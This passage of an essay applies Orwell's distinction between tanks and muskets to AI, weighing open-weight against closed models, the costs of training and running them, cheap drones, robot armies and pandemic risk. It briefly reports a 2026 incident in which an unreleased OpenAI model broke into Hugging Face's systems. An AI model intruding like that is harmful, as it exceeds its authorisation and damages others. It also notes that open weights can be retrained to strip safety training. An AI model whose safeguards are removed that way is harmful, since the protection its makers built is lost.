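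The armies in the study shrank again after 1970, when cruise missiles and other precision weapons came into use. If mass armies did give ordinary people bargaining power, people lose some of it when governments need fewer soldiers. Drones and automated armies raise the same concern.

### The forecasts of 1945

Orwell's best prediction was that the great powers would not use the bomb on one another. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and no war since 1945 has approached the scale of the Second World War. His prediction that they would use the bomb, or threaten to, against countries that could not retaliate was less accurate. The United States hinted at nuclear attack during the Korean War and the Taiwan crises of the 1950s, but it accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using the bomb.

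Orwell was wrong about how few states would have the bomb. Nine do now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Pakistan and North Korea are poor countries, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction that only three or four industrial giants could build it. But every bomb came from a large government programme, and no private group has made one. The spread of the bomb has therefore helped some small states against large ones, but it has not helped citizens against their governments. North Korea's bomb protects one of the world's harshest dictatorships from invasion, much as Orwell feared, although the country is nothing like a super-state.

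His prediction for "subject peoples" failed most plainly. He thought the bomb would make their position still more hopeless, but within about thirty years the European overseas empires had almost disappeared. The United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193. France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960, during its war against Algerian nationalists, and conceded independence two years later. Guerrillas also outlasted the Americans in Vietnam, and first the Soviets and then the Americans in Afghanistan.

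Orwell can be defended in two ways. Soviet tanks crushed revolts in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, so his forecast held for some decades inside the Soviet empire. Guerrilla war is also an obvious candidate for the new "method of fighting" that he thought might reverse the trend. But the defence based on guerrilla war weakens his second premise, that the bomb was the dominant weapon of the age. The bomb had very little effect on the outcome of these wars, which depended heavily on cheap automatic rifles, mines and mortars, along with heavier arms from friendly governments. If an age can have one dominant weapon for wars between great powers and another for guerrilla wars, the rule gives two conflicting answers. The winners in Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan also set up one-party or clerical rule, so the independence won with cheap weapons did not bring their people much freedom.

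Orwell expected the owners of the bomb to be oligarchies "under one disguise or another". The United States, Britain, France, India and Israel have all kept competitive elections while owning nuclear weapons, and the world has far more democracies than it did in 1945. The American scholar Elaine Scarry made probably the best argument on Orwell's side in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She pointed out that an American president can order a nuclear attack without the consent of Congress or of a large army, and argued that this removes a check citizens used to have on war. That is a serious loss of democratic control, but it covers one decision, and American voters can still remove the president who makes it.

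The Soviet collapse is the strongest evidence against Orwell's forecast of an epoch "as horribly stable as the slave empires". The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and no foreign army on its soil. That August, hardliners had sent tanks into Moscow to save the old system, but some of the crews joined the crowd, the units ordered to storm the parliament building held back, and the coup collapsed within three days. The Los Angeles Times observed that Orwell was no more farsighted than anyone else about what happens when a super-state falls apart. He had, however, given up the idea of an everlasting slave empire by 1946, and his third super-state, an East Asia led by China, looks more plausible now than it did in 1991.

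## How is the essay used in arguments about AI?

Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), began a series of four articles on AI in August 2025 with Orwell's distinction between tanks and muskets. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025), Stanley recalls that ChatGPT looked to him like a tank when it appeared in November 2022. It ran on a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and only a few giant companies had the expertise, data and money to build one. By 2025 he saw reasons to hope that language models would turn out more like muskets, because more companies could build them and engineers had compressed some enough to do useful work on people's own computers.

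Stanley fears that one or a few companies will control the models everyone relies on, and that they will filter what people learn, record what they ask and shut out customers they dislike. Orwell thought people with muskets were harder to oppress because they could fight, whereas Stanley thinks people with their own models would be freer because no company could watch them or cut them off. He sorts technologies as Orwell did, but his reason doesn't involve armed revolt, so the mixed record of muskets and rifles in real revolts does little to weaken his case.

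Stanley pairs Orwell with Langdon Winner, a political theorist who argued in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) that some technologies require or favour particular kinds of authority. Nuclear power, for example, needs hierarchy and tight security, while solar power suits a decentralised society. Winner considered danger as well as cost, writing that the atomic bomb must have a centralised chain of command because it is so lethal. By that reasoning, the bomb Orwell imagined, as cheap as an alarm clock, would need stricter central control than an expensive one, though his rule would class it as democratic.

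Stanley proposes judging whether language models will spread or concentrate power by watching how much they cost to train, whether people can run good ones on their own hardware, and whether open-source models and research stay healthy. He doesn't think the technology alone determines the outcome. Soviet dissidents copied banned writing on photocopiers, but a manufacturer can build in a hidden mark that links every copy to one machine. Television suits a despot, but free-speech law and independent broadcasters can make it less useful to him.

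Stanley had used the rule before, in *Personal Rights in the Age of Omnipresent Cameras*, a 2014 magazine article that Technology and Society republished online in 2017. He asked whether new devices would be more like tanks or longbows. Cheap cameras let people film police officers who abuse them, but they also let police departments track people across a city. As with the siege guns of the fifteenth century, the price of one device is a poor guide to who gains from it. Both sides can afford a camera, but few private citizens can link thousands of them into a network.

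An essay in Miller's Book Review, *What Orwell's '1984' Reveals About the Threat of AI*, also quotes the rule. It asks whether AI is more like the atomic bomb, from which Orwell supposedly saw no escape, or like language, which he thought people could still use well. That overstates his despair, since in 1945 he allowed that a new way of fighting might reverse the trend. The comparison with language also counts against the rule, because language is free, yet the rulers in *1984* make it one of their main instruments of control. The essay opens with a claim by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that the biggest risk from AI is *1984* rather than *The Terminator*. Sacks was talking about governments using AI to lie and rewrite history, which is unrelated to the price of weapons.

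### Did the tank become a musket?

Stanley's hope rested partly on his belief that making models bigger no longer improved them as much. *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, improved its models mainly by enlarging them. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. GPT-3 had more than a thousand times as many, and GPT-4 reportedly cost over $100 million to train. But GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained strong models for far less money than its American rivals.

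The plateau did not last. Models improved so quickly that in 2026 the US government began to require export licences for two made by the American company Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* recounts. Stanley had noticed that companies were spending more on training models further in particular skills and on letting them compute for longer before answering. Companies with the most computing power gain the most from both methods. So even if enlarging the basic model brought smaller gains, rich companies could still spend money on other ways to make their models more capable.

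Open models, however, did better than Stanley had reason to expect. In *Open vs. Closed* (2025), he cited an informal survey whose respondents guessed, on average, that open developers would take 16 months to reproduce the best closed model. By February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) put the delay at only a few months. According to Palladium, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about as well as Fable on standard tests. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it on suitable hardware.

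The makers of most open-weight models publish the parameters but not the training data, so outsiders can use and alter a model but cannot rebuild it. People who rely on open-weight models therefore depend on a few companies, many of them Chinese, to keep releasing new ones, much as the American rebels depended on France for gunpowder.

The evidence from local hardware is mixed. Stanley reported in *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (2025) that by late 2024 a laptop could run a model as capable as GPT-4. But he also noted that anyone can run an email server, yet nearly everyone uses Gmail or a similar service because it is easier. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* cites research finding that closed models take about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, although open ones are often cheaper. Stanley argues that the few people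 who run their own servers still matter because they keep that option open for everyone else. That is probably true, but the option protects people only if they can use it when they need to.

### Too dangerous to concentrate, or too dangerous to spread?

In the summer of 2026 several prominent people in the AI industry argued along Orwell's lines without citing him. On 24 July Microsoft published an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which 235 companies signed (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Three weeks later the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied it, and Baker and Amodei then debated the larger question in public.

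Baker saw two ways to deal with a dangerous technology, and favoured distributing it widely over letting regulation concentrate it in a few chosen companies and politicians. According to a Chinese account of the exchange by 瓦砾村夫 (2026), *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*, he wanted as many AI systems as possible to exist, so that at least one would be likely to share his values. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had told Axios (2026) a few days earlier that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing.

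Amodei called this a false choice. He said AI "structurally" tends to concentrate power because of the scaling laws, the measured pattern that models improve with more computing power and data. He thought open weights help a little but mostly shift power to whoever owns the most chips. He recommended rules that bind the biggest developers and spare their smaller rivals, and compared good institutions to courts, which protect the weak better than a mob does. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*, reports that Sacks called Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture". Sacks meant that Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

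Amodei's claim is like Orwell's claim about expensive weapons, but stronger. A poor country with a few atomic bombs, such as North Korea, can deter a rich one that has thousands. If the scaling laws continue to hold, AI may have no similar point at which a country has enough to deter a richer one. Each increase in spending would buy a better model, so a poor country or a private group could keep improving its own and still fall further behind. Whether this gap matters depends on whether the better model can defeat the worse one.

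Companies on both sides of the dispute have a commercial interest in it. Amodei's company sells access to closed models. Nvidia, which signed the letter, sells the chips that people use to run open models, so it would gain from the shift of power that Amodei describes.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, sided with Baker, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. He had made his case at greater length in a speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week, which *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes. He said that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants, and that a handful of American and Chinese companies should not control them all. He compared restricting AI for security reasons to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century. His answer to the cost of training is Project Tapestry, in which countries, universities and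 companies train one large model together. Each shares only the parameters with the others, not its data.

LeCun is mostly concerned with power between states, and Baker more with power within them. The difference matters for Tapestry, whose first workshop drew participants from Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, among other countries. A shared model could make those governments less dependent on American companies without giving their citizens any more freedom, just as Abyssinians used rifles to defend their independence while an emperor ruled them.

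Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety, compares today's AI systems to 1960s mainframes in *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory. Mainframes were huge, expensive and tied to the military, but Californian hobbyists later helped bring about the personal computer. Barak sees no sign of a similar shift in AI, because the scaling laws favour ever larger data centres. He fears that a concentration of power "could be the 'default path'", but he thinks people and legislators can still choose another.

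The comparison with mainframes fits the best models better than the rest. Each year's best model needs a bigger data centre than the last, while a model of any given ability gets cheaper, which is how GPT-4's abilities reached the laptop in less than two years. Both trends can continue for a long time. By Orwell's rule, the first would concentrate power and the second would spread it. His only criterion for choosing between them is that the weapon must be dominant.

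### One model, several prices

Whether AI counts as a cheap weapon in Orwell's sense depends heavily on which cost someone counts, as the example of a trillion-parameter model, the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2 from 2025, shows. Newer models may be larger, which would raise the costs, but the answer would still depend on which one is counted.

Training is the first and largest expense of an AI model. Companies seldom publish what they spend, but Cottier and colleagues, in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of 2.4 each year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Only governments and very rich companies can afford that, so judged by training cost, a leading model is like Orwell's tank, an expensive weapon that tends to concentrate power.

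Copying the finished model costs almost nothing. At four bits per parameter, it takes up about 500 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download in about eleven hours. Muskets were never this easy to reproduce. The British government collected the Home Guard's rifles in 1944, but nobody can take back copies of a model. Microsoft (2026) conceded in its letter supporting open weights that a developer loses control of them on release.

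Running the model falls somewhere between the two. Two of Apple's largest desktop computers, which cost about $9,500 each in 2025, had enough memory to hold it and answer one person at a time. Together they cost roughly as much as a car, which a newspaper or a small political group could easily afford. But few companies can make the chips, so the model most resembles the breech-loading rifle, whose users also depended on sellers and smugglers. In a statement published by Anthropic (2026), Amodei complained of "rampant smuggling" of advanced chips into China. Running a million copies at once takes data centres, so at that scale the model is more like a tank.

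Orwell wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only while there is "no answer to it". By that condition, whether an open AI model helps the weak also depends on what they use it for. A reporter who wants to search 100,000 leaked documents needs only a model that is good enough for the search, and it works just as well if the government has a better one. A rebel group that wants to break into the government's computers may find the same model useless, because the government's stronger model may already have found and repaired the flaws that the rebels' model could exploit.

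Baker cited a 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Baker, only an open model provided a remedy. One incident can't establish a general rule, but this one counts against the assumption that the most expensive model can always defeat cheaper ones.

### Cheap drones and robot armies

Orwell's rule applies more literally to armed drones. By 2025 Ukraine was building small explosive drones for about $500 each, and they regularly destroyed Russian tanks worth millions. A pilot steers the drone by video, but the enemy can jam the signal. Cheap AI guidance keeps the drone on target after the signal fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in 2025 that this guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent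 to 70–80 per cent.

A drone that costs less than a good rifle and can destroy a tank looks like a democratic weapon in Orwell's sense. In 2023 resistance groups in Myanmar used adapted commercial drones to help capture dozens of army posts. But the army, which had more money, then acquired large numbers of drones and jamming equipment, which helped it retake some of the lost ground even though drones were still cheap.

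Better AI could also return the advantage to the great powers. If drones win by telling decoys from real targets, or by coordinating with hundreds of others, the onboard model matters more than the frame and the explosive. A larger model needs more advanced chips and more training data, and few countries have both. Industrial plant would then become important again, unless engineers can compress the best models to run on cheap chips, as they have done with language models.

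In a 2014 Quartz essay on drones, the economist Noah Smith argued that for several centuries rulers had needed masses of ordinary people with guns, which gave those people some power over their rulers. Robot armies would end that need, he argued, so a small elite could hold down everyone else regardless of public opinion. In Andreski's terms, the military participation ratio could fall almost to zero.

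Smith's argument implies that cheap weapons need not give ordinary people power. A ruler who wanted to use ten thousand muskets had to find ten thousand people willing to fire them, but could simply buy ten thousand robots, and could buy more as the price fell. Robots could not join a crowd of protesters, as tank crews did in Moscow in August 1991. The ruler would still depend on the engineers who maintain the machines and write their software, but a few hundred specialists are much easier to watch and reward than a million conscripts.

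Moritz von Knebel (2026) develops this link between automation and democracy. The same reasoning applies outside the army, since a government that can fund itself from automated industry has less reason to fear strikes or citizens refusing to pay taxes.

### When cheapness itself is the danger

Some cheap weapons might be too destructive for anyone to want them widely available, which is the worry behind Orwell's idea of an atomic bomb as simple to make as a bicycle. Amodei fears that capable models could help people use easily obtained materials to turn viruses into weapons able to start a pandemic, while vaccines and other defences take years to produce and distribute. A company can monitor a closed model and refuse dangerous requests. But anybody can download the weights of an open model, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out, and retrain it to do what its maker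 had trained it not to do. LeCun considers such dangers greatly overstated. If they are real, though, Baker's hope that many AI systems will keep one another in check looks weak, because peaceful users could not undo the release of a virus, however many of them there were.

The usual reply is that central control is dangerous too. In 2026, an American export rule on Fable and Mythos covered every foreign national, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic responded by switching off Fable for all users worldwide, so one government department's decision ended everyone's access. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that a company that controls access may come to see itself as governing the technology, and that its good intentions are no substitute for a system of government. Barak adds that governments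 have often used real threats to justify taking away freedoms. He writes that there were many Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, but that in hindsight the loss of liberty was not worth it.

That precedent is weaker if a single mistake could kill millions, since nobody could wait for hindsight. Still, the reply shows that a licensing office can do harm even when the danger it guards against is real. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and proposes that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, pass safety tests before release. This would not affect most cheap models. But he admits that the tests would have to be global to work, and include China, because a dangerous model released in one country can be on computers everywhere within a day.
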